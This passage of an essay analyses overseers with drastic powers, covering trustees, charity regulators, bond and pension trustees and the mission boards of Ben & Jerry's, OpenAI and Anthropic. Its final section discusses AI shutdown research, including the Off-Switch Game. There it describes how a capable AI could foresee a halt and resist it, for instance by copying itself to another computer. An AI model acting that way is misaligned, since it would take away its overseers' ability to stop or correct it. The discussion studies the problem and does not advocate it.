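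The court does not make the decision afresh. Matthews (2026), in *Albemarle John Cator & Ors v Ceawlin Henry Lazlo Thynn*, a judgment about family trusts of the Longleat estate, lists three things that it checks:

- The trustees have in fact decided to act in this way.
- A reasonable body of trustees, properly advised about their powers, could have reached that decision.
- No conflict of interest distorted it.

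The judge can approve a decision without thinking it is the best one, so two boards of trustees facing the same facts could obtain approval for opposite decisions. The judge will refuse a decision that no sensible trustee would make, or one that a trustee made for the wrong reasons.

Trustees who want the protection of a court's approval must disclose everything relevant, including facts that count against their plan. The hearing usually involves no cross-examination, and beneficiaries cannot challenge the decision once it is approved, so judges are careful about giving approval, but they can be too careful. In 2014 the Court of Appeal upheld approval for the sale of Tottenham House, a stately home in Wiltshire, over the Earl of Cardigan's objections. Lord Justice Vos wrote that "caution cuts both ways", and that a court should not withhold approval just because something better might turn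 up.

A more recent ruling narrowed this protection. Receivers had sold assets connected with Blackpool Football Club after a judge approved the terms, and the company that had owned the assets sued the receivers for selling too cheaply. The Court of Appeal dismissed the claim but held that approval gives no general immunity. It prevents a later claim only on issues that the first judge decided, and only by people who took part in the first case or were represented in it. If a court has decided only that a sale was honest and rational, a beneficiary may still be able to argue that the trustees were careless about the price.

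Matthews calls this a significant change. Trustees could previously apply without naming an opponent, but now they must name at least one, who must have time to prepare evidence. He warns that when a decision cannot wait, trustees may not apply at all, and may then decide against using a power they would once have used with confidence.

### Dissolving a charity

A charity has no owners who can agree to end it, so the decision often falls to a court or a regulator. In August 2020 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, sued to dissolve the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights organization with millions of members, incorporated in New York in 1871. She alleged that its leader, Wayne LaPierre, and other executives had diverted millions of dollars for their own benefit. According to the complaint, the NRA spent more than $1 million in four years on private flights without LaPierre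 on board.

In January 2021 the NRA tried to pre-empt its dissolution by filing for bankruptcy in Texas, while announcing that it was in its strongest financial condition in years. It said openly that it planned to leave New York, much as a flight clause moves a trust out of a court's reach. A bankruptcy judge dismissed the case that May because the NRA had not filed it in good faith.

James's attempt to dissolve the NRA also failed when Justice Joel Cohen dismissed that part of her suit in March 2022 (*People of the State of New York v. National Rifle Association*, reproduced by FindLaw). New York courts allow the state to dissolve a corporation only for "grave, substantial and continuing abuse" that harms the public. They have dissolved a sugar refiner that joined a monopoly and a company that tricked small businesses into unfair equipment leases. The alleged misconduct at the NRA, however,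 mainly harmed the NRA itself and its members. Cohen also gave some weight to the members' freedom of speech and assembly.

New York Business Divorce's *New York Judge Spares NRA Corporate Death Penalty* (2022) reports James's reply that a charity need not be a sham for a court to dissolve it. Cohen did not say otherwise, but he found dissolution disproportionate because James was also seeking the executives' removal and repayment of the money, and those remedies would deal with the misconduct she alleged.

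At that stage of the case, Cohen had to assume that all of James's factual allegations were true. In the threshold formula, this makes p, the probability of serious trouble, equal to 1. Ending the organization is then right whenever L, the harm of leaving it running, is above zero. L can be negative once an overseer counts the good that a badly run organization does and the lesser remedies available. Suppose the misconduct does 60 units of harm, the organization's legitimate work is worth 40, and removing its leaders would cut the harm to 10. L is 20 if the leaders stay and −30 if they are removed, so when removal is available, further proof of past misconduct would not justify dissolution.

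The lesser remedies had an effect, and the NRA is still operating. LaPierre resigned in January 2024, and the next month a jury found that he had cost the NRA $5.4 million and should repay most of it. Cohen later barred him from paid office there for ten years.

Since 2016, the *Charities Act 2011* has let the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, direct a charity's trustees to wind it up without a court order. The Commission must first open a formal inquiry and find misconduct, mismanagement or a need to protect the charity's property. It must also be satisfied that closure is in the public interest, and either that the charity does not operate or that its purposes "can be promoted more effectively if it ceases to operate".

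That last test compares the mission's prospects with and without the organization. When the Commission closes a charity, the remaining money goes to another with the same purposes, so less is lost if the closure was a mistake. UK Fundraising's *Charity Commission winds up military charity following inquiry* (2018) describes a charity whose online shop had advertised T-shirts with Nazi symbolism. The Commission closed it and passed its funds to another charity with similar aims.

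The Commission must give public notice and consider any responses. It must normally wait at least 60 days before making the order, but can act sooner to prevent misconduct or protect property. A bank would not survive two months of public warning because its depositors would withdraw their money. A charity may lose donors in that time, but it usually has no depositors. Charity lawyers complain that the notice need not give enough detail for anyone to respond usefully.

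The Commission rarely uses this power. When Parliament debated the bill, the minister expected one or two orders a year (Parallel Parliament, *Charities (Protection and Social Investment) Bill*, 2015). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Charities (Protection and Social Investment) Act 2016 Post-Implementation Review* (2020) counted three since the power began, among about 168,000 charities. By spring 2019 the Commission had also used its other new powers to issue 25 official warnings and disqualify 36 people from running charities. The Charity Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (2026) records 44 warnings, 25 disqualified trustees and 69 new inquiries for that year.

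Trying milder measures first can take years. The Commission opened an inquiry into Afghan Heroes, another military charity, in 2013 and appointed an interim manager in 2014, but did not announce that it would order the charity to close until December 2018 (Civil Society, *Charity Commission to order closure of a second military charity*, 2018). The Commission told the 2020 review that the main drawback of the power to order closure was that it depends on the trustees' cooperation unless an interim manager is in charge. The people the Commission must direct to close the charity may be the ones whose conduct led to the order.

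### Bond trustees and the power to call in a debt

A company that borrows by selling bonds may owe money to thousands of investors, who cannot each monitor it. It therefore appoints a trustee, usually a bank, to act for all of them. The trustee's strongest power is acceleration, which makes the whole debt payable at once. A company with $50 million in cash and $500 million of bonds due in 2032 might be able to repay them on time but not immediately. Clauses in its other loans often let those lenders demand repayment too.

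Under the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, which covers most bonds sold to the American public, the trustee has to do little beyond what the bond contract specifies until the company defaults. In a 1988 case, an investor complained that a trustee had waived a notice period, which helped the company Centronics redeem its bonds before an interest payment was due. The court held that the trustee had no duty to bargain for anything in return for the waiver.

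After a default, the trustee must use its powers as a prudent person would in managing their own affairs. The contract defines what counts as a default and usually gives the company time to fix the problem, such as 30 days for a missed interest payment and 60 days after a formal notice for most other broken promises. If the company fails to fix it, either the trustee or the holders of 25% of the bonds can typically demand immediate repayment of the debt. Holders of a majority of the bonds can often cancel that demand.

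A minority can therefore bring down a company that most of its lenders want to save. In 2017 Aurelius, a hedge fund with more than 25% of one series of bonds issued by the American telephone company Windstream, declared a default over a 2015 property deal. Windstream had not missed a payment. It issued new bonds to investors who would vote to waive the default, but in February 2019 a federal judge ruled that the waiver was invalid and that Windstream owed Aurelius about $310 million. Windstream filed for bankruptcy ten days later. Many investors suspected that Aurelius also held contracts that would pay out if Windstream defaulted. A lender with such contracts can gain from a closure that harms every other lender, which is a good reason to check an overseer's interests before letting it act.

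A trustee usually refuses to act on bondholders' instructions until they promise to cover the trustee's costs and liabilities. A trustee may earn a few thousand dollars a year from a bond issue, but a lawsuit over a disputed default can cost millions. Few banks would take the job without this indemnity, but the power to call in the debt may go unused because no bondholder wants to pay for it.

The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited these demands in *Concord Trust v Law Debenture Trust Corporation* (2005). Bondholders of Elektrim, a Polish company, believed it had defaulted by suspending a director they had chosen, and told the trustee to call in the debt. The trustee wanted an indemnity large enough to cover a damages claim from Elektrim if there had been no default. The judges held that calling in the debt without a default would have no legal effect, so Elektrim would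 have no such claim and the trustee could not insist on protection against it.

That reasoning works better in law than in markets, because a company whose trustee has publicly demanded half a billion dollars may lose its other lenders before a court can declare the demand invalid.

### Mortgage-bond trustees who did not act

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks pooled thousands of home loans in trusts and sold investors the right to the repayments. The sellers promised that the loans met certain standards, and had to buy back any that did not. The trustees were largely responsible for enforcing that promise. Many of the loans were bad, but the trustees forced few repurchases, and investors who had lost billions of dollars sued the trustees for doing too little.

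The contracts often made it easy for a trustee to do nothing. It had to act as a prudent person only after an "event of default", which generally meant that the company collecting the repayments had failed to correct a problem within a fixed time of receiving written notice. If the trustee never sent the notice, it could argue that no event of default had occurred and that its stricter duty had never begun. Judges disagreed about whether a trustee could rely on its own failure to send the notice. Many contracts also made the duty depend on what the trustee actually knew, which gave it a reason not to investigate.

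Investigating was expensive too. A trustee's annual fee was often less than 0.01% of the value of the loans, or under $100,000 for a $1 billion trust. If checking a loan file cost $200, checking 5,000 files would use up more than ten years of fees.

In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York made these cases harder to win by holding that the 1939 Act did not apply to many of the mortgage trusts and that investors had to prove a trustee's failures loan by loan. Many of the suits ended in settlements, so they produced few clear rulings on what a prudent trustee should have done. But they show that it can be very hard to hold an overseer responsible for missing a problem if its duty to act begins only when it learns of the problem.

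One trustee did act, after 22 large investors pressed it to. In 2011 Bank of New York Mellon, trustee of 530 trusts holding loans from the lender Countrywide, agreed to settle the trusts' claims for $8.5 billion and asked a court to approve the settlement. Other investors argued that the sum was far too small and that the trustee had a conflict of interest, because Countrywide's owner, Bank of America, had agreed to indemnify it. A New York judge approved most of the settlement in 2014, and an appeals court approved all of it the next year. As in England, the courts asked whether the trustee had acted reasonably and in good faith, not whether it could have obtained more.

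### Pension trustees who can wind up a scheme

Many British employers promised their staff pensions based on salary and set up trusts to hold the money. Some schemes' rules allow the trustees to wind up the scheme without the employer's consent. Others allow this only in certain circumstances, such as when the employer stops contributing.

Winding up a scheme can create an enormous debt. Under section 75 of the Pensions Act 1995, the employer then owes

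cost of buying every pension from an insurer + cost of winding up − scheme assets.

Insurers charge more to take on pensions than trustees normally assume they will need to pay them, because insurers must hold capital and make a profit. Suppose a scheme has assets of £800 million and its trustees expect to need £900 million to pay its pensions. The employer is probably paying off the £100 million shortfall over several years. But if an insurer would charge £1.2 billion to take on the pensions and winding up would cost £20 million, the section 75 debt is £420 million, due at once.

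An employer that could pay the £420 million has good reason to fear the power, because trustees who used it would secure every member's pension in full. The employer might agree to pay an extra £150 million over five years to avoid a winding-up. Trustees can also ask for a mortgage over the company's property or a guarantee from its parent company, and the threat of winding up strengthens their bargaining position even if nobody mentions it.

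If the debt would ruin the employer, the trustees have to consider how much they would recover. Suppose that winding up the scheme now would bankrupt the company and bring in £100 million. If the trustees wait, they will receive £300 million if the company survives but only £40 million if it fails later. V is the £200 million the members lose if the trustees wind up the scheme when the company would have survived, and L is the £60 million they lose if the trustees wait and the company fails. The trustees should wind up the scheme only if they think the chance of failure is above 200/260, or 77%. At 50%, waiting is worth £170 million on average, so the company can safely assume that the trustees won't wind up the scheme.

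When a company's pension debt is larger than the business, the trustee can end up owning most of the company, as happened at the food company Uniq. By 2010 Uniq's pension scheme was short by more than £400 million, many times what the company's shares were worth. The trustee gave up its claims on the company in return for about 90% of the shares, and in 2011 another food company, Greencore, bought Uniq for £113 million. The scheme got far less than it was owed, but probably more than it would have got from a bankrupt company. The trustee's leverage came from the size of the deficit and the prospect of insolvency, so it did not have to wind up the scheme. There are few public examples of trustees using the power to wind up a scheme against a solvent employer, partly because such negotiations are usually private.

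Section 75 can also destroy an employer that nobody meant to harm. When the pottery group Waterford Wedgwood collapsed in 2009, the Wedgwood Museum was the only solvent employer left in the group's pension scheme. Five of the scheme's roughly 7,000 members worked for the museum, but the law made it liable for the whole deficit of about £134 million and did not allow anyone to consider whether closing it was worthwhile. The museum went into administration, and a judge ruled in 2011 that its collection could be sold to pay the debt. Donations and public funds totalling £15.75 million saved the collection in 2014.

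In a 2002 case about the Bradstock insurance group, the High Court confirmed that trustees could accept less than the full debt an employer owed its pension scheme when enforcing it would bankrupt the employer and leave members worse off. Parliament later created the Pension Protection Fund, which pays most of the pensions that members of a failed employer's scheme would otherwise lose. Trustees now have to be careful about agreeing to reduce the debt, because in many cases the scheme would lose its right to that protection.

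The fund creates the same temptation as deposit insurance, since trustees could take risks with a scheme's money and leave the fund to cover the losses. In 2009 the trustee of the Ilford scheme asked the High Court whether it could spend the assets on full pensions for some members and leave the rest to the fund. The judge held that this would be improper. Because the trustee asked before acting, the court prevented a misuse of the trustee's powers that would have been hard to undo.

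Section 75 is still the basis of the debt in 2026. Since October 2021, anyone who deliberately avoids such a debt without a reasonable excuse has risked up to seven years in prison. But the power to wind up a scheme gives many trustees less leverage than it used to. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which made pensions cheaper to buy from insurers, and many schemes can now afford to buy all of theirs. If one of these schemes were wound up, the debt would be zero, and its trustees and employer are more likely to argue about who should get the surplus.

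### What other overseers can borrow from trustees

Trust law ties drastic powers to defined events, but a definition can be too narrow or too easy to avoid. Windstream had never missed a payment when its bondholders declared a default, while the mortgage trustees could watch investors lose billions without the contractual trigger being met. A definition works better if the overseer also has a duty to look for the event, because an overseer without that duty is safer not knowing whether the event has happened.

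Other overseers could copy the practice of asking a court first. Suppose a court would stop a fraction m of mistaken closures and never stop a justified one. If the delay would let through harm h when the trouble is real, and the hearing costs c, asking is worthwhile when

m(1 − p)V > ph + c.

If an overseer is 60% sure of trouble, V is 100, c is 2, and a court would catch half of the mistakes, a hearing saves 20 on average. If the delay lets through 20 units of harm, the average loss from holding the hearing is 14, so it is worthwhile. If the delay lets through 50, the average loss is 32, and the overseer should act without a hearing. This explains why officials can seize a bank without a hearing but James must prove her case against the NRA. A court that only asks whether a decision is reasonable may catch few mistakes, because a reasonable decision can still be wrong.

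Trustees also have some protection if they make an honest mistake. Since 1896 English courts have been able to excuse a trustee who acted "honestly and reasonably" and "ought fairly to be excused". An American bond trustee is not liable for an error of judgement made in good faith, unless it was negligent in finding out the facts. Without such rules, a trustee might do nothing and let beneficiaries suffer a large loss, to avoid a small risk of having to pay for a mistake. Making the protection depend on a proper investigation is sensible because it encourages overseers to find out more before they act.

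The comparison with regulators fails because trustees and regulators must count different people's losses. A regulator is supposed to consider everyone, but a pension trustee owes loyalty to the scheme's members. Suppose that bankrupting the employer in the earlier example, when it could have survived, would also cost its workers and suppliers £400 million. Counting those losses raises V from £200 million to £600 million and the threshold from 77% to 91%. Trustees who are 85% sure that the company will fail should then wind up the scheme for their members' sake, although a regulator would leave the company alone.

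The duty of loyalty also prevents trustees from building a reputation for toughness. A regulator may close one bank at a loss to deter others, but a pension trustee usually has one scheme and cannot sacrifice its members to deter other employers.

Loyalty to a purpose is harder to enforce than loyalty to people. A pensioner can sue a careless trustee, but when a trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries, somebody else has to notice the failure and have the legal right to challenge it. The attorney general usually fills this role for a charity, but a private trust that holds power over a company may have nobody to do so.

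## Boards and trusts that can override investors

Some companies have mission guardians, directors or trustees whom investors do not choose and who may override investors for the sake of the company's stated purpose. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) identifies only three companies whose guardians had a purpose sharply at odds with investors' interests from the start: the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI eventually used their power, and both times the result was close to the opposite of what they wanted.

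### Ben & Jerry's

When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave an independent board primary responsibility for the subsidiary's social mission and brand. Unilever appointed two of the 11 directors. The other nine chose their own successors, and only they could remove one another. The board could block any licence of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever kept control of money and operations, and chose the chief executive.

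For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected.

On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had made and sold its ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The board objected to his sales in territory that Israel has occupied since 1967. Israeli law barred him from refusing customers there while selling in Israel, so ending those sales probably meant leaving Israel. The Unilever-appointed chief executive nevertheless added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that this was not its position.

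At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and Zinger sued. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion, about thirty times the $326 million it had paid for Ben & Jerry's. But Unilever also published disappointing results that week, and press reports linked the fall to rising commodity prices. New York's pension fund held $111 million of the shares, less than 0.1% of a company worth about $150 billion. The dispute clearly cost Unilever money and took up management's attention, but nobody has worked out how much of the $10 billion fall it explains.

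In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the business in Israel and the occupied territories, including the rights to the Hebrew brand names. He can now sell the ice cream there indefinitely and no longer depends on Ben & Jerry's to renew his licence.

Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians harmed investors and defeated their own mission, which they call "double trouble". That is right if the directors wanted the sales to stop, but if they mainly wanted their company to have no part in the sales, they got much of that, because Ben & Jerry's no longer profits from them. The directors also sued Unilever, which settled by agreeing to buy Palestinian almonds and give $5 million to human-rights groups, though the two sides then fought over which groups should receive the money. Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one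 of the paper's disputes.

The board could refuse a licence, but Unilever controlled the business and could get around the refusal by giving part of it away. The directors were also easier to remove than the agreement suggested. In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands into a new company, Magnum. Magnum limited the independent directors to nine years of service, including years already served, which forced out the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

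### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had much more power than Ben & Jerry's. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 moved its business into a subsidiary that could raise money from investors. The nonprofit's directors fully controlled the subsidiary, and their duty was to build AI that is safe and benefits humanity. OpenAI warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", but Microsoft still committed up to $13 billion.

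On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed him from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outsiders: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. The chair, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest. Microsoft, which owned 49% of the subsidiary, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

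By Monday Microsoft had announced that Altman and Brockman would join it to lead a new AI research team. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. On 22 November the board announced that Altman would return as chief executive. All the directors who had dismissed him left the board except D'Angelo.

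The directors meant to replace a chief executive, and the danger to the company came from how others responded. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, found in March 2024 that the directors had not expected to destabilize OpenAI. Stokel-Walker (2026) recalls in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the firm also attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. Fried and Reiter rely on press reports that safety was at least part of the reason. The two explanations overlap, since a board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it cannot judge whether the company's products are safe.

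Sutskever gave more detail in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying, and he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his evidence came from one executive, Mira Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He testified that he had not expected the staff to cheer, but had not expected them to feel strongly either way. The directors had therefore badly underestimated how much a mistake could destroy, because they thought they were only choosing between two chief executives.

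### What Helen Toner said about destroying OpenAI

Talk of destroying the company began after the dismissal. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". According to The New York Times, Toner replied, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission." In his deposition, Sutskever recalled a similar exchange, in which executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner answered, in effect, that it would be consistent.

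Toner gave her own explanation to The Wall Street Journal that December. She said that a company lawyer had been trying to make the directors resign immediately by claiming that they would breach their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart. She answered that OpenAI was an unusual organization whose mission came first. She also said that the directors had dismissed Altman to strengthen OpenAI.

Her remark was reasonable as a statement of the directors' duty. If a nonprofit exists to make AI safe and its own company becomes a danger, closing the company may be the best way to serve the nonprofit's purpose. But the remark does not show that she wanted OpenAI to collapse, and the board backed down before the company could collapse.

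Collapse would probably have done little for the mission anyway, because most of the staff would have gone on building similar systems at Microsoft, which OpenAI's mission did not bind. The threshold formula can allow for this. If a share t of the harm simply moves elsewhere when an overseer ends an organization, the overseer prevents only (1 − t)L, and ending it is the better choice when

p > V / (V + (1 − t)L).

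If V is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 10% when none of the harm moves elsewhere and 53% when nine-tenths of it does. If all of it moves, destroying the organization is never worthwhile.

### Why the staff could reverse the decision

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled it. The board lost because the people who made the company valuable could leave together. Each of them had to guess what the others would do, like the depositors in Schilling's model.

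Suppose a job at OpenAI is worth 100 to an employee if most colleagues stay and 20 if most leave, while a job elsewhere is worth 40. An employee who doesn't know what the others will do should leave only if the chance of a mass departure is above 75%. If Microsoft then offers everyone a job worth 80, that threshold drops to 25%. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much more believable, even though almost nobody moved.

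Signing the letter carried very little risk for an OpenAI employee, because the signatories promised to leave only if the board refused their demands. The letter also let employees see how many others had signed. Unlike depositors in a bank run, they could show the board what a mass departure would lead to without first leaving.

Many employees also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. The board could not offer a similar payment and gave staff few details of what Altman had done, so they had little reason to accept a large loss to support its decision.

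By Monday the directors were effectively choosing between reinstating Altman and ending the company. The bank run in the first section follows the same sequence, in which removing an executive leads to closure. A board that will not let the company collapse can use its power to dismiss a chief executive only if enough of the staff will tolerate the dismissal. The directors held out for a weekend, telling employees that the dismissal was the "only path" to defend the mission, and then gave in.

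Fried and Reiter think the episode may have left OpenAI less safe. Altman stayed, while Sutskever and Murati, whom press reports described as among the more safety-minded leaders, eventually left to start competing companies. They might have left anyway, as senior AI researchers often do, and nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved under a different chief executive.

### OpenAI after October 2025

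In December 2024 OpenAI proposed making its nonprofit a large shareholder that no longer controlled the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit, would not accept this. Under the plan they approved in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept control. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The plan also removed the cap on investors' profits.

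The Foundation owns 26% of the new company, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and staff 47%. Only the Foundation can appoint directors. Holders of two-thirds of the other voting shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but the Foundation can immediately fill the empty seats. The directors must consider only the mission, not investors' losses, when they make decisions about safety and security.

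The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safeguards and can halt the release of a model even if it passes the company's own risk tests. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is on the Foundation's board but not the company's. When the restructuring took effect, all the other Foundation directors sat on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. The chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model, so the committee has to intervene to stop a release.

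Fried and Reiter think a repeat of 2023 is unlikely soon, but they argue that it is still possible because the guardians have kept almost all their old power. They overlook that the committee's power to halt a release gives the guardians a milder option than dismissing the chief executive. Staff are less likely to threaten to leave over a three-month product delay than over a dismissal, and the committee can lift the halt if it turns out to be a mistake.

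### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and later gave a Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to choose most of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the trust's design, which they helped draft, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust's purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and it has no beneficiaries. Anthropic chose the initial five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The company and some long-standing stockholders can sue to enforce the trust.

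A supermajority of stockholders could change the trust, including its powers, without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful, but Anthropic has not published the figures, so critics could not tell how much power the trust really had. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an online essay, raises the possibility that investors could change or abolish it fairly easily.

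In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus for selling shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock. The table adds details from Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
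| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the directors the trust does not choose | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

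The trust still chooses four of the seven directors now that Anthropic is a public company. Its power is indirect, because the prospectus gives trustees no authority over strategy or daily management, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes. Its power also depends on filling its four board seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of them was vacant in early October 2026 and that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break ties, so he would have decided any matter on which the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three.

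Some form of override remains after the listing, but outside investors no longer seem to control it. Before the listing, loops found no override in the company's charter and inferred that it was in the trust's unpublished agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the prospectus allows for the trust's special share ceasing to exist, in which case the directors would still have to follow the company's public purpose.

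The change matters because the founders run the company that the trust is supposed to watch. An override held by outside investors protects them from overseers who sacrifice too much profit, but when founders and employees hold it, it protects the managers from their own overseer. The new arrangement also has advantages, because investors who care only about profit can no longer remove the trust by themselves, and the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, which weakens their financial reason to remove it.

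The founders' special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders leave. The trust may therefore be weakest while the founders are in charge, which could be when Anthropic makes its most important decisions about AI.

### Too much power or too little

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little. Guardians gain nothing personally from pursuing the mission, while founders, investors and employees with shares press them to put profit first. Fried and Reiter accept this but add that guardians can also do too much. Nobody can dismiss them for harming investors or pays them according to how well they serve the mission, so they may take a costly stand that achieves nothing. Fried and Reiter therefore favour an investor override like Anthropic's original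 one, which they call a "kill switch". They expect it to make guardians more careful, and to let investors remove them if it does not.

Three companies provide very little evidence for this. Even if only half of all such arrangements ended badly, two out of two would do so a quarter of the time. The guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI also served for a combined 25 years or so before their crises, or about one crisis every 12 or 13 years. At that rate, a company would have about a 78% chance of avoiding a crisis in its first three years, so the lack of one at Anthropic so far is very weak evidence that the override works.

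It is also unclear what would have happened without guardians. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis. That is plausible for the Israeli licence, since Unilever opposed the decision, but less clear for OpenAI, because ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives they do not trust. A list of crises also leaves out whatever the guardians prevented, for example if Ben & Jerry's board saved a factory or its existence discouraged Unilever from proposing something worse.

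The override may also fail when the guardians are most needed. Investors are likely to judge a guardian's decision by what it will cost them. Suppose guardians block ten AI projects, of which six are safe and four are dangerous, and investors override every decision that costs them more than $1 billion. If half of each kind cost that much to block, the override lets three safe projects and two dangerous ones go ahead. If blocking a safe project causes a loss of 1 and allowing a dangerous one causes a loss of 9, the override prevents a loss of 3 but causes a loss of 18. Guardians who expect to be overridden may never try to block projects that are expensive to block, and outsiders would then see no conflict.

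Fried and Reiter acknowledge that an override weakens guardians' ability to protect the public. They also point out that guardians at one or two companies can do little if rivals without guardians take up the projects they abandon. This second problem exists whether or not investors have an override.

There is also evidence of drift toward profit. OpenAI's founding mission described its work as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but the company dropped those words when it took in investors in 2019. It removed its profit cap in 2025. Anthropic had committed to pausing work on dangerous models, but in February 2026 it dropped that commitment for cases where a competitor had released a comparable or better model. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that such drift may be inevitable, partly because employees paid in shares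 care more about profit than about the mission.

The guardians may have accepted these changes for good reasons rather than because they gave in to investors. OpenAI could not have paid for its research with donations, and a company that pauses alone may fall behind a less careful rival. But outsiders cannot easily tell a good reason from an excuse. The same board can also make both mistakes, by ignoring small problems for years and then taking a drastic step it has not prepared for.

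### What trust control cost at Hershey

The Hershey Trust, which supports a school for children in need, controls the American chocolate company Hershey. In July 2002 news broke that the trustees planned to sell the company so that the trust's money would depend less on one business. Hershey's shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because he thought it would hurt the town of Hershey. A judge temporarily blocked the sale, and the trustees abandoned it in September. The shares dropped to $65.

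In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated that, after adjusting for movements in the wider market, news of the planned sale raised the value of the shares by more than 25% and cancelling the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trust itself bore about $850 million of that loss, so the attorney general's intervention reduced the wealth of the charity he was supposed to protect.

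The estimate measures what investors lost, which is only part of what a guardian should count. Some of a buyer's price might have come from closing factories in the town, at the workers' expense. Share prices also usually jump when a company is for sale, even if its current owners run it well.

Fried and Reiter argue that Hershey should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because the Hershey Trust needs the company to make money for the school, while OpenAI's mission may require it to give up profit. If Klick and Sitkoff are right, trust control cost investors a lot even at Hershey, where the mission and profit mostly agreed. Control by OpenAI's board could cost investors much more, but it might also prevent much greater harm. Nobody could estimate the cost of the events of November 2023 in the same way, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange.

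## When the overseen system can anticipate the off switch

Bank managers and OpenAI's staff could resist their overseers because they could see what was coming. A capable enough AI system could do the same. Halting such a system means stopping it while it is running, either permanently or until someone clears it to restart. A system that can predict a halt might prevent it, for example by copying itself to another computer. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so the system would not need to fear death to resist being halted.

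Researchers often describe what such a system "prefers". *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) explains that this only means the system acts as if it had preferences, much as a chess program acts as if it wanted checkmate.

### The Off-Switch Game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a system would have a reason to leave its switch working. Their game has a robot, which is considering some action, and a human. The robot moves first and can

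- act at once, bypassing the human,
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off,
- switch itself off.

The human gets a value of U if the action goes ahead and 0 if the robot is off. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for the human, but only the human knows U.

Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the human will allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone. The hospice regulator gained from waiting in a similar way, but the robot leaves the decision to someone better informed.

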